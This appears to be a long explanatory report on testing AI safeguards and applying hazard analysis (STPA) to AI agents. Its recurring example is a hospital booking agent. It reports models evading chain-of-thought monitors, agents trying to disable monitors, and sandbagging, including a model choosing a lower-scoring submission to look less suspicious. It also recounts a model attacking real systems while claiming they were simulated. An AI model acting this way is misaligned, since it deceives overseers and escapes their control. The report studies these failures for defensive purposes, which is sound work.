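To test protection against malicious people, a red team acts as the attacker. The team needs to be free to adapt, because real attackers look at what the safeguard blocked and try something else. Testing only a fixed list of known attacks may show only that the developer prepared for those attacks. Google DeepMind has reported on this problem, and *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* draws the lesson that tests without adaptation can create false confidence.

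Even a good red team's conclusions are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how much effort went into them. One way to convey this is to report the cost. For example, a hypothetical red team might have got past one model's safeguards for $50 and another's for $300, but found no way past a third model's after spending $15,000.

Those figures would separate weak safeguards from a much stronger one, which a plain pass or fail would not do if the team eventually broke all three. They would be less useful as a forecast, because the price covers finding a method. A working method can be cheap to copy, so the next attacker may pay almost nothing. The $15,000 figure is also only where the team gave up, and a criminal group expecting to make a few hundred thousand dollars from stolen patient records could afford to continue.

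Some safeguards detect misuse after the fact, and testers have to score these differently. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude models judge each conversation for misuse just after replying. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

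The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which can itself be wrong. A harmful conversation that both miss doesn't lower the score. There is reason to think existing detectors do miss such conversations, because Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified. The false-positive rate would mean 10,000 false alarms for somebody to sort through in every million harmless conversations. A flag that arrives after the reply cannot prevent it. In the hospital, a late alarm about a deleted appointment would satisfy the requirement only if staff could still act before the appointment was due.

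Evaluators can test safeguards against a model by instructing the model to evade them. OpenAI told Astra-class models to evade the monitors that read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It found that they could, though the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This weakens any argument that relies on the monitor alone, since the monitor matters most when the model is misbehaving, but it doesn't show that the models would try to evade a monitor without instructions. OpenAI has since tested monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to disable them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

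### Faults and loads

Engineers have long tested protections in similar ways. In fault injection, they deliberately cause a fault, for example by cutting off a sensor or shutting down a server, and check whether the rest of the system detects and contains it. In stress testing, they increase the load beyond what they expect in service to learn where and how the system breaks. Leaving an administrator's password where an agent will find it resembles fault injection, and having a red team commit more and more resources until a safeguard fails resembles stress testing.

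The comparison suggests a test that doesn't require an AI. In the illustrative hospital, the testers could delete the weekly patients' appointments themselves on the practice copy of the software and see whether anything raises an alarm. At present nothing would. Once the hospital has added an automatic check that compares the appointments before and after each change, the testers can repeat the deletion to confirm that the check works. That result doesn't depend on which model issued the command, so a supplier's update to the model would not invalidate it.

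The comparison with classical safety engineering is limited because some sources of failure can adapt. Unlike a dead sensor, an attacker will look for new ways to defeat a safeguard, and a capable model might too. Bridge designers can estimate the strongest wind their bridge will meet and add a margin, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how hard someone will try to break a model's safeguards. A language model may also respond differently to the same input, so a single run without a failure is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

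### Measuring the right thing

A test can produce a precise number and still have poor construct validity. For example, a model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it would leave a person in crisis without support or direction to human help. Caroline Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic counts this as a failure. In biology and cybersecurity, the company wants a model to help with legitimate requests while withholding the operational details that would enable harm.

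The remedy is to count unhelpful refusals as failures too. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* also asks this of researchers who apply for the company's grants. FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects, so a model that refuses everything does well on the harmful half and badly on the other. At the hospital, an agent that declined every request to change a booking would never delete an appointment by mistake, but it would also decline to restore one that was already missing, and the hazard would remain.

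Another weakness is testing with only a single prompt. Many early evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). People who want something harmful often ask for it in stages. In an Anthropic example reported by Business Standard, a user prepares a romance scam while claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the scam. Anthropic therefore has one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

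Longer conversations carry more risk even when the user isn't escalating. If a model had an independent 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn, about 18% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one. A single-prompt test would measure only the 2%. The illustrative agent might also drift over an afternoon, as a clerk asks it to remove exact copies of a booking, then near copies, then any two bookings for one patient at one clinic.

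Evaluators must then judge the replies, and they increasingly use language models for this because models can read far more transcripts than people can. These judges may overlook harmful content, or favour longer answers or models from their own developer. One might pass a dangerous reply because it came with a warning. Anthropic recommends checking them against human experts. This matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, and the judge catches all of these failures but also wrongly fails 2% of the good runs. The reported failure rate would be about 3%, and roughly two-thirds of the recorded failures would be the judge's mistakes.

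Test questions can also leak into a model's training, or training can resemble the test so closely that a good score is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic faced this problem after the release of Claude 4, when it needed to reduce "agentic misalignment", its term for harmful actions a model chooses while working as an agent. Training on a small set of conversations in which the model advises users about ethical dilemmas cut the failure rate to zero. This result is more convincing than a zero reached by training on scenarios like the test, because giving advice is a different situation from the one tested, and Anthropic singles out the method for how well it generalised. OpenAI's amended system card identifies which of Astra's behaviour tests the company built after training, so readers can make a similar judgement.

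Anthropic's recommendations come from its experience building tests, and following them would not show whether a test is relevant to a particular hospital. A test could have excellent graders, use long conversations and treat refusals fairly, but still cover a situation that never arises there.

### A topic is not a hazard

Much of the published testing starts from a list of topics. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests a chatbot with prompts from "hazard categories" such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm, and grades it by how often its answers break the benchmark's rules. FORTRESS does something similar for national security and public safety. The results let buyers compare models cheaply, and a very poor grade is a good reason to choose a different model.

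For a public chatbot, a topic can correspond fairly closely to a hazard, because the answer on the screen may be the only step between the system and a loss. Even then, one topic can cover several hazards. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online, tested 11 chatbots with a benchmark called Elevate. In The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, the foundation's Mackenzie Rice says earlier work concentrated on practical help, such as planning an attack or developing weapons. Her team wanted to know what chatbots do while a person is still developing the motivation to cause harm. A chatbot could refuse every request for attack plans and still encourage the grievance behind them, and a single score for "extremism" might conceal that difference.

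For an agent inside a larger system, the gap is wider. "Cyber" could refer to an outsider using the model to break into the hospital, to the agent tampering with a software library that other organisations install, or to patients' names appearing in an error log that all staff can read. These states have different causes and need different safeguards. Zero Energy concerns the break-in, and AISI's behaviour test of Astra concerns the tampering. Neither has much to do with the error log. A benchmark of privacy questions would also miss it, because the model could answer every question correctly and still write patients' names to the log.

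A hazard test for the illustrative hospital would start from the hazard that the live software omits an appointment a clinician has ordered. The testers would fill the practice copy with invented bookings, including some for patients who come every week for the same treatment. They would queue the clerk's request to remove "old duplicate bookings" and repeat the test many times, varying the request's wording. After each run, a short program would compare every appointment with the clinician's order. The testers would record how often the agent removed a genuine appointment and, when it did, whether staff received an alert in time to restore it.

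This test needs no AI judge because each appointment can be checked directly against the order. It also produces separate figures for the agent's mistakes and for those that go undetected, so the hospital can tell whether to change the agent's instructions or repair the alarm. The model's supplier could not have written the test without knowing how the hospital books its weekly patients.

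## Testing a model that may know it is being tested

Suppose the illustrative agent goes through that deletion test 200 times and never removes a genuine appointment. This is evidence that it will leave genuine appointments alone in the hospital's live software, but only to the extent that a faulty agent would probably have failed the test. A faulty agent might pass because it notices that the patients in the practice copy are invented, some of them perhaps called "Test Patient 14", and behaves differently than it would in the live software.

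### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can quantify this. If 50 of 1,000 models (5%) have a hidden fault and the test never raises a false alarm, all 950 sound models pass. If the test catches 90% of the faulty models, the other 5 pass too, so a model that passes has a 5 in 955 chance of being faulty, or about 0.5%. If the test catches only 30%, 35 faulty models pass, and the same clean result would leave the hospital with a 35 in 985 chance that its model is faulty, or about 3.6%.

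More generally, let p be the probability of a fault before the test, d the share of faulty models that the test catches (its detection rate), and f the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. The probability of a fault after a clean result is then:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A test that flags 30% of faulty models and also 30% of sound ones leaves the probability at 5%, exactly where it started.

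Repeating a test makes only some faults more likely to be found. If the hospital's agent wrongly deleted appointments at random in one run out of 50, 200 runs would have about a 98% chance of revealing the fault. If it deleted them only when it took the patients to be real, and it always recognised the practice copy, 200 runs on that copy would not reveal the fault.

### Noticing a test, and doing badly on purpose

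Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It may not change the model's behaviour. When it does, the usual worry is that the model behaves better in the test than it would in deployment. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy institute briefing, describes a model that presents itself as more cooperative or honest than it is, particularly if it infers that developers release only models that look safe.

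Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, mainly threatens capability evaluations, because a developer who underestimates what a model can do may release it with too few safeguards.

A model can also do worse or behave differently in a test for reasons that aren't strategic. The practice copy might lack a tool that the agent uses on the live server. Training can also suppress an ability by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) gives the example of a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only hides it. Training a model not to refuse requests can have a similar effect if the model stops refusing openly and instead does poor work without saying so.

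Anthropic found both kinds of cause in Claude Mythos Preview. On a test of how precisely a model can control how often it takes an action, Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6. The transcripts suggested an innocent explanation for this suspicious result. All the models tended to second-guess themselves whenever their method called for the action, and Mythos Preview recovered from this less often. In a different test, the model deliberately chose a lower-scoring submission from several that all had an unfair advantage, in order to look less suspicious. Anthropic remained moderately confident that sandbagging had not undermined its results, but less so than for earlier models.

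Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake the effects of a badly designed experiment for scheming. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few experiments that test causes lead researchers to read too much into what models do. One remedy is to change only the feature thought to matter, such as the patients' names, and see whether the behaviour changes.

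The motive makes no difference to the Bayes calculation, because a faulty model that passes by accident lowers the detection rate just as much as one that passes on purpose. But it matters a great deal for fixing the test. If the model passed only because the practice copy lacked a tool, adding the tool fixes the problem permanently, whereas a model that is looking for signs of a test may find new ones in the improved copy.

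### How often models notice

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Counting the times a model writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test gives a minimum, because a model can suspect one without writing so. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's measurements of Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested that this happened in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing.

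In its risk reports, Anthropic treats this as a serious weakness in its evidence. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 called it the biggest challenge in the company's alignment assessments, the tests and investigations it uses to look for harmful goals and tendencies in a model. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its tests were recognisably unrealistic, but judged the problem adequately managed for models of that ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August the company had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

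Later, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated while it attacked real targets.

Anthropic at first accepted the model's account and attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief. It then reran parts of the incident with evidence altered to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way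 let it continue the task, and that the company's earlier claims about what the model believed had been too strong.

So a model that believes "this is only a test" doesn't always behave better. It can also use that belief to excuse harmful actions, and an evaluator who discards every transcript in which the model mentions a simulation could discard the worst failures. But keeping them all can make the results harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, always after treating something in its surroundings as fake. This time it was right, so the figure is hard to apply to real systems.

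Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. This is the case in the calculation where a model has a fault and the test does not detect it.

### Planting faults on purpose

Engineers who inspect aircraft parts for cracks also need to know how many they miss. They prepare a set of parts, some sound and some with planted cracks of known size, and have inspectors examine them without knowing which are which. The share of cracks that the inspectors find at each size is the probability of detection. To show that this probability is at least 90%, an inspector might have to find 29 planted cracks out of 29, because someone who caught only 90% of cracks would find all 29 less than 5% of the time.

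The counterpart in AI is an auditing game. One team trains a fault into a model, and another team looks for it without knowing what it is or whether there is one.

Taylor and colleagues ran such a game on sandbagging. Their red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, performing below their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers prove that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag but had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity.

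The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three sound models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Training a model on a single correct answer from the test worked better for elicitation than for detection. It restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the sound models too, which made the two harder to tell apart. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, and Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for now. The technique was much less effective when the training examples came from a different task, and models that hide an ability for reasons of their own may resist it better than models trained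 to respond to a password.

Anthropic's exercises on its own audits went better, at least until the spring of 2026:

| Planted fault | Who looked for it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Odd behaviours that prompts induced in an older Claude model | An automated auditor alone | Found 7 of 10 |
| Subtle misalignment trained into four models | An automated auditor, then a brief human review | Rated all four worse than the comparison models |
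| Open sabotage trained into three models | A person working with an automated auditor | Found all three and cleared both sound models |
| Harmful coding that appeared only under particular conditions of use | Anthropic's alignment audit | Missed it |

Anthropic took the first three, together with an earlier exercise in which human investigators traced a planted fault, to suggest that its methods catch at least the large majority of the behaviours it studied. The results are also consistent with much lower detection rates. An audit that caught only 40% of saboteurs would still find three out of three about 6% of the time, and seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%. Nobody had trained the three saboteurs to hide their actions, and all the models were weaker than the ones whose release depended on the audit.

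The audit missed the planted behaviour in the most recent exercise that Anthropic described in its April report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic points out that its monitoring of models in use did detect the behaviour, and that the conditions that trigger it did not occur in the company's current internal work. This is a fair defence of the company's overall safeguards, but it doesn't improve the audit's detection rate, and those conditions could begin to occur as soon as somebody gave the model a new tool.

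Alexa Pan of Redwood Research argued in July 2026 that this detection rate is poorly established, and the published exercises support her. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (five of them from a practice round) and a single blue team are too few to estimate a rate. More games would narrow the range, but they would not show whether the rate applies to faults that arise by themselves. A fault that researchers train into a model may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, and nobody has a collection of natural ones to compare it with. Crack inspectors face a milder version of this problem, because a planted crack resembles a natural one fairly closely. Unlike a crack, a model may also change its behavior when someone inspects it.

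METR reached a similar view on different grounds in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's February report. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the sensitivity, or detection rate, of the alignment assessment. METR already knew of milder misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, including cheating on METR's own tasks, and suspected that there was more. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide harmful goals from the assessment. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

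### Better tests and other evidence

Developers have three main responses, and the most obvious is to make the tests more realistic. In many of its tests, Anthropic has given the model the real instructions and tools of its coding product, filtered out implausible messages, and based scenarios on its staff's work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, in which the model acts as a coding assistant inside an AI company. Three Anthropic models committed no sabotage in these tests. AISI adds that a sophisticated model might act only when it was confident of success, and that its method might not catch such a model. Realism alone wouldn't solve that problem, because a model that cautious would also pass up most real opportunities for sabotage.

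Researchers can also intervene inside the model with a technique called steering. They find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies the recognition of a test, suppress it, and run the test again. When Anthropic did this to Mythos Preview, the model became modestly more willing to go along with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. These results are mildly reassuring, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a hidden fault, and it didn't use the technique in its most realistic tests.

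If Mythos Preview is sound, suppressing its awareness should change little, and the result doesn't show how much awareness would help a faulty model pass. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) raises this point against the claim in Anthropic's August report that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the company's assessments. He argues that awareness undermines them much more if a model is dangerously misaligned. Bayes' rule supports his argument, because the detection rate is by definition a rate among faulty models.

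Other internal measurements have had mixed results. In the auditing game, detectors trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tasks. But they also raised false alarms over the harmless quirks, and the blue team struggled to tell when to trust them.

The remaining option is to combine several kinds of evidence, so that a fault that doesn't show up in one may show up in another. Anthropic relies most on its staff's monitored everyday use of a model before release. Because this use is real work, evaluation awareness cannot distort it, but everyday work includes few of the strange or extreme situations that a tester would create.

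How much the combination adds depends on whether its parts miss the same faults. Suppose a second test, used on the same 1,000 imaginary models, also catches 30% of the faulty ones. The chance that a model which passes both tests is faulty falls from 3.6% to about 2.5% if the tests miss faults independently, but stays at 3.6% if they miss exactly the same faults.

In one of Anthropic's exercises, monitoring caught the planted fault that the audit had missed, so the two had different blind spots on that occasion. In another, an automated monitor also accepted Mythos 5's written claim that its surroundings were simulated, and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Anthropic found that the monitor flagged about half when it saw only the actions and their results, without the model's reasoning.

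The illustrative hospital can't retrain its supplier's model or measure its internal activity, but it can let the agent work on genuine requests for a month while an engineer approves every change, and have a short program compare the appointments before and after. The program never reads the agent's explanation, so the explanation can't affect the comparison. A month of ordinary requests might not include one from a clerk asking for "old duplicate bookings", so the hospital would also need the staged test.

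## Hazard analysis of an AI system

The hospital in the example can run a test with weekly patients only because someone thought of them. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for such cases, preferably before anyone builds the system. Engineers have several methods, each starting from a different question.

### Four questions about the same system

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components, write down the known ways each can fail, and trace the effects through the system. This works well for the hospital's database server, whose disks wear out in familiar ways, but badly for the mistaken deletion of weekly appointments. The agent removed what it took the clerk to mean, the approval rule covered exactly the changes it was written to cover, and the database deleted the rows it was instructed to delete. No component failed, so engineers would have nothing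 to enter in the FMEA table.

Analysts use fault tree analysis to find the combinations of events that could produce one unwanted event. They put that event at the top, here "the live software omits an ordered appointment", and join the possible causes below it with "and" and "or". In one branch, three things would have to happen together: the agent deletes a genuine booking, no engineer reviews the deletion, and no automatic check detects it. Preventing any one of them would stop that branch from producing the omission. Engineers can also assign probabilities to the events if they have failure records to base them on.

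Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, rejected fault trees for their study of AI coding agents. They object that a fault tree traces an accident to failures of individual parts and assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. The objection is slightly overstated, since an analyst can include a misunderstood request in a tree as easily as a broken pump. But a fault tree gives the analyst little help in identifying such a misunderstanding in the first place.

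A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method for finding ways a process could depart from its designers' intent. A team goes through a plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the purpose of each. Applying "more" to "remove duplicate bookings" raises the possibility that an agent removes more than the duplicates, as happened with the weekly patients. So a HAZOP team could have found this hazard if somebody had written the task down beforehand. But the agent accepts whatever arrives in its queue. As Carlucci and colleagues point out, HAZOP assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent, and it doesn't account for an adversary. If an outsider hides an instruction in a bug report, the agent may carry out a task that nobody at the hospital intended.

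In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, the analyst identifies which actions would be unsafe, and in what circumstances, given who controls what. An action can be unsafe even if no part of the system has failed. The analyst needs to know who or what can act on each part of the system, and what they find out afterwards. For an AI system in a hospital, this is usually easier to establish than a list of failure modes, because the hospital grants the permissions itself. It becomes harder if the AI agent finds a password that nobody meant to give it.

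### Losses and control

STPA's four steps begin with defining the losses, the system boundary and the hazards. The hospital already has its two losses (harm from missed treatment and disclosure of records) and the two hazards that could lead to them (missing or wrong appointments and unauthorised access). Requirements 1 and 2 came from restating these hazards as conditions the system must prevent.

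The boundary should include everything the hospital has some control over, including the request queue, the agent's permissions, the approval rule and the server that deploys changes. The supplier's training of the model lies outside the boundary, so the analysis has to treat a changed model as an external event, as an aircraft designer treats bad weather.

The second step is to draw the control structure. A controller is a person, program or organisation that makes decisions about something else. It sends control actions down to the thing it controls and receives feedback from it. It also has a "process model", meaning its beliefs about the state of that thing, and these can be wrong or out of date. In words, the hospital's diagram looks like this:

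| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | The agent | Approves or refuses changes to the database's structure; pauses the agent | The agent's requests for approval |
| Other engineers and clerks | The agent | Put requests in the queue | A note from the agent when it closes a request |
| Supplier | The agent | Updates the model | None from the hospital |
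| Agent | The live software and its database | Deploys code; adds, changes and deletes bookings; switches error logging on and off | Test results from the practice copy; the database's replies |
| Clinicians | The live software | Order appointments | The appointments on their screens |

The table lists the agent both as a controller and as something that others control. It also shows that the engineer on duty hears from the agent only when it asks for approval, so the one person who could pause the agent is not told about deletions that need no approval. Clinicians know which appointments they ordered but have no way to reach that engineer. The supplier can change the agent without anyone at the hospital finding out.

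### Four ways to be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst takes every control action in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. Deleting a booking isn't unsafe in itself, so each entry has to name the circumstances as well as the controller, the action and the hazard. Here is one entry of each type:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The engineer on duty does not pause the agent while it is removing appointments that clinicians have ordered | Hazard 1 |
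| Provided | The agent deletes bookings that look like duplicates but are separate weekly appointments | Hazard 1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent deploys a new patient search page before the access rules that protect it | Hazard 2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent leaves detailed error logging on after fixing a fault, so patients' names collect in a file that all staff can read | Hazard 2 |

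None of these entries involves an attacker or a rare skill, and one is a human action. A capability evaluation would not have tested for any of them.

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about, and how the hazard could arise even without one. Carlucci and colleagues set out four questions for this, which they take from later work by Thomas. For the deletion of weekly appointments, the answers might be:

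- **Could the agent act unsafely on correct information?** It reads the bookings accurately but takes "duplicate" to mean the same patient, clinic and time of day.
- **Could it act unsafely because its information is wrong or late?** The practice copy contains no weekly patients, so a trial run of the deletion passes every test.
- **Could a correct command go astray?** The agent lists the right bookings by number, but the server holds the command until a nightly job has renumbered them.
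- **Could the command arrive intact and still have the wrong effect?** The database removes one of two identical bookings, as it should, but the display treats this as a cancellation and hides the other one too.

A better model might avoid the first cause, but it wouldn't help with the last two, where the agent's command was correct.

### Three requirements for the hospital

The analyst then writes requirements that would block these causes or limit their effects. Each requirement should come with a test that the system could fail.

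- **Requirement 3:** The agent must not be able to delete an appointment directly. It may mark one for removal, and the database must remove it only if another booking for the same clinician's order remains, or if a clinician has withdrawn the order. *Test:* on the practice copy, testers queue many versions of the "old duplicate bookings" request and also issue deletion commands themselves with the agent's password. Every appointment with a valid order must survive.
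- **Requirement 4:** Within ten minutes of every change, and after every nightly job, a program that the agent cannot edit must compare the appointments on display with the clinicians' orders. If any is missing or wrong, the program must alert the engineer on duty and pause the agent. *Test:* testers remove, alter and hide appointments by hand. Each one must trigger an alert and a pause within ten minutes.
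- **Requirement 5:** If the supplier changes the model, the deployment server must hold all the agent's changes for an engineer's approval until the new version has passed the hospital's hazard tests. *Test:* testers connect a different version without warning. The server must hold its next change.

Requirement 3 deals with the first three causes, because the database applies the rule at the moment of removal, whatever led the agent to send the command. The last cause, where the agent removed the right booking but the display hid the other one, needs Requirement 4, because that program checks what staff see. The ten-minute figure is invented, and the hospital would have to set the real one based on how soon after a change a patient could be due. Requirement 5 works only if the supplier labels its versions reliably, so the hospital would need to require this in the contract.

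All three requirements come from tracing a single unsafe action. The hospital would need to analyze the search page and the error log in the same way before it could say much about Hazard 2.

### Translating STPA to AI

Most guidance on STPA deals with systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, since revised) examined what has to change when engineers apply it to machine learning. The study covered three very different real systems. The first was a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second, in Canada, used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to adjust insulin doses automatically. The third was the use of image generators by artists drawing storyboards for video.

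The lead author did the analyses, and her depth of access varied by system. For the sepsis system, she held a preliminary meeting with a developer and a data scientist and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin system, she met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, she ran eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, including developers and artists. She checked the hazards she found against the literature and with experts, and her co-authors reviewed the results.

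Rismani and colleagues kept the four steps, with changes they described in a guideline called PHASE. They expanded the list of losses to include harms such as loss of privacy or creative diversity. They drew boundaries around the processes of development and use, because developers control their data and design choices but not what a model learns. They also found that a component's place in the control structure can change. For example, if a hospital requires doctors to follow the sepsis warnings, the warning system in effect controls the doctors, even if its designers call it a decision aid.

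Rismani and colleagues made their largest addition to the fourth step, where they included causes that arise when a model's abilities change through retraining, updates or wider use and the safeguards aren't adjusted to match. Requirement 5 addresses one such cause.

The sepsis case also shows that testing the model alone can miss errors in how doctors use it. A baby might still die because a doctor misread a warning or trusted it too much, even if an audit found the model's accuracy acceptable. An analyst can trace the misdiagnosis back through the control structure and ask whether the fault began in the training data, the model, the doctor's understanding of the model, or some combination of these.

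The study is good evidence that a trained analyst can carry out STPA on quite different AI systems, but weaker evidence that she will find more with it than with another method. The group's earlier comparison on image generators favoured STPA over FMEA, partly because STPA took account of how a company organises its work. But the three case studies had no comparison group, and the same person conducted the analyses and drew the lessons. None of the systems was an AI agent. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that results depend on the analyst's choices, and suggest that several people with different backgrounds analyse the same system and compare their lists.

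*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of algorithms in the public sector, recommends involving people whom a system affects indirectly. At the hospital, a receptionist or a patient might mention weekly treatment well before a software engineer thought of it.

### What STPA adds to a threat model

AI developers' safety policies refer to threat modelling, expert workshops and forecasting as ways to identify how their models could cause harm. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) points out that these policies don't describe a systematic method for finding hazards, which makes it difficult to check whether developers have missed any.

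Mylius applied STPA to the setting of a published safety case sketch, which covered an AI agent working inside an AI company, and looked for causes of harm that the sketch had not made explicit. The analysis added technical, organisational and human causes. For example, even if all the software worked as designed, staff might detect a problem but lack the authority to shut the system down, or their managers might delay a shutdown because an important project was behind schedule.

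The comparison favored STPA because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius acknowledges this, and also that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The exercise mainly supports using some systematic method and keeping a record that links each cause to an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss. When part of the system changes, that record shows which conclusions need to be reviewed.

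Hazard analysis and evaluation would inform each other. If a safeguard works only while the model lacks some ability, the analysis identifies that ability as one evaluators need to measure. The people in charge then use the result to correct their beliefs about the model, which are part of the control structure. At the hospital, Requirement 3 assumes that the agent can't obtain an administrator's password. A capability evaluation can test whether it could obtain one, and a behaviour test can show whether it would try.

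Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and correcting these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for developers who worry that the analysis takes too long, though the pilot concerned conventional software. Mylius proposes that AI companies try the method on one threat first, count the new causes it reveals, and compare their severity with the staff time spent.

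### Trials on AI agents

Carlucci and colleagues studied a case closer to the hospital's. They applied STPA to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI developer, which they built from public documents. The controllers in their control structure are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. One of the unsafe actions, stopping the agent too late, also arises in the hospital. The team might notice the problem in time but have to wait for permission to act, or the warning might sit in a queue. According to the public material they used, human reviewers see a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends, when the agent's code may already be in use.

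One of the eight hazards in the analysis is that the safeguards no longer match the model's actual abilities or autonomy. The resulting requirement is to keep the two matched. If they stop matching, the system must detect the gap and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

They also tried functional resonance analysis (FRAM), which looks for ways that ordinary variation in people's work can combine to create a hazard while every control works as designed. It revealed a gradual decay that could plausibly occur at the hospital. Exceptions to the permissions accumulate, staff switch off alarms that never seem to find anything, and the same number of reviewers must handle more and more changes. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken several protections at once. In another pattern, the reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before reading the code,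 and so tends to check whether the code does what the agent described. Requirement 4 avoids this by comparing only the appointments.

Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents, so they can show that the weaknesses are plausible but not that any company has them. They do not rank the hazards because they lack data on how often such events happen. They also expect that other analysts working from the same documents would draw a different structure and find different hazards.

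In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use the analysis to derive rules that a computer can enforce. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to a calendar managed by an agent. The appointment clashes with a meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, revealing the reason. No one attacked the agent, and reading a calendar and sending an email are both ordinary tasks for it.

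Doshi and colleagues begin with what each person affected by the system values, such as privacy, and treat a violation of that value as a loss. They derive a requirement that emails contain only essential details, then turn it into a data rule that no email may contain anything private to the user that the recipient isn't entitled to see. A separate program would inspect every tool call before it takes effect and block it, allow it or ask the user. It could also require a follow-up, such as an email to every participant after a meeting is moved.

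They tested the idea on a formal model of the agent and its tools, using software that explores all possible sequences of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the software quickly found a leak. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This result is stronger than 200 clean test runs because it covers every sequence within the limit, whatever the language model does. But it applies only to the formal model, and only if the private data is labelled correctly. They planned a program to enforce the rules on a real agent but had not yet built it.

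Their version of STPA, as they describe it, derives requirements from losses without using a control structure or the four types of unsafe action. It might therefore miss a late shutdown or a supplier's unannounced update, neither of which is a tool call. Requirement 3 at the hospital is the kind of rule they propose, but Requirements 4 and 5 came from gaps in the control structure.

### Can anyone list the hazards in advance?

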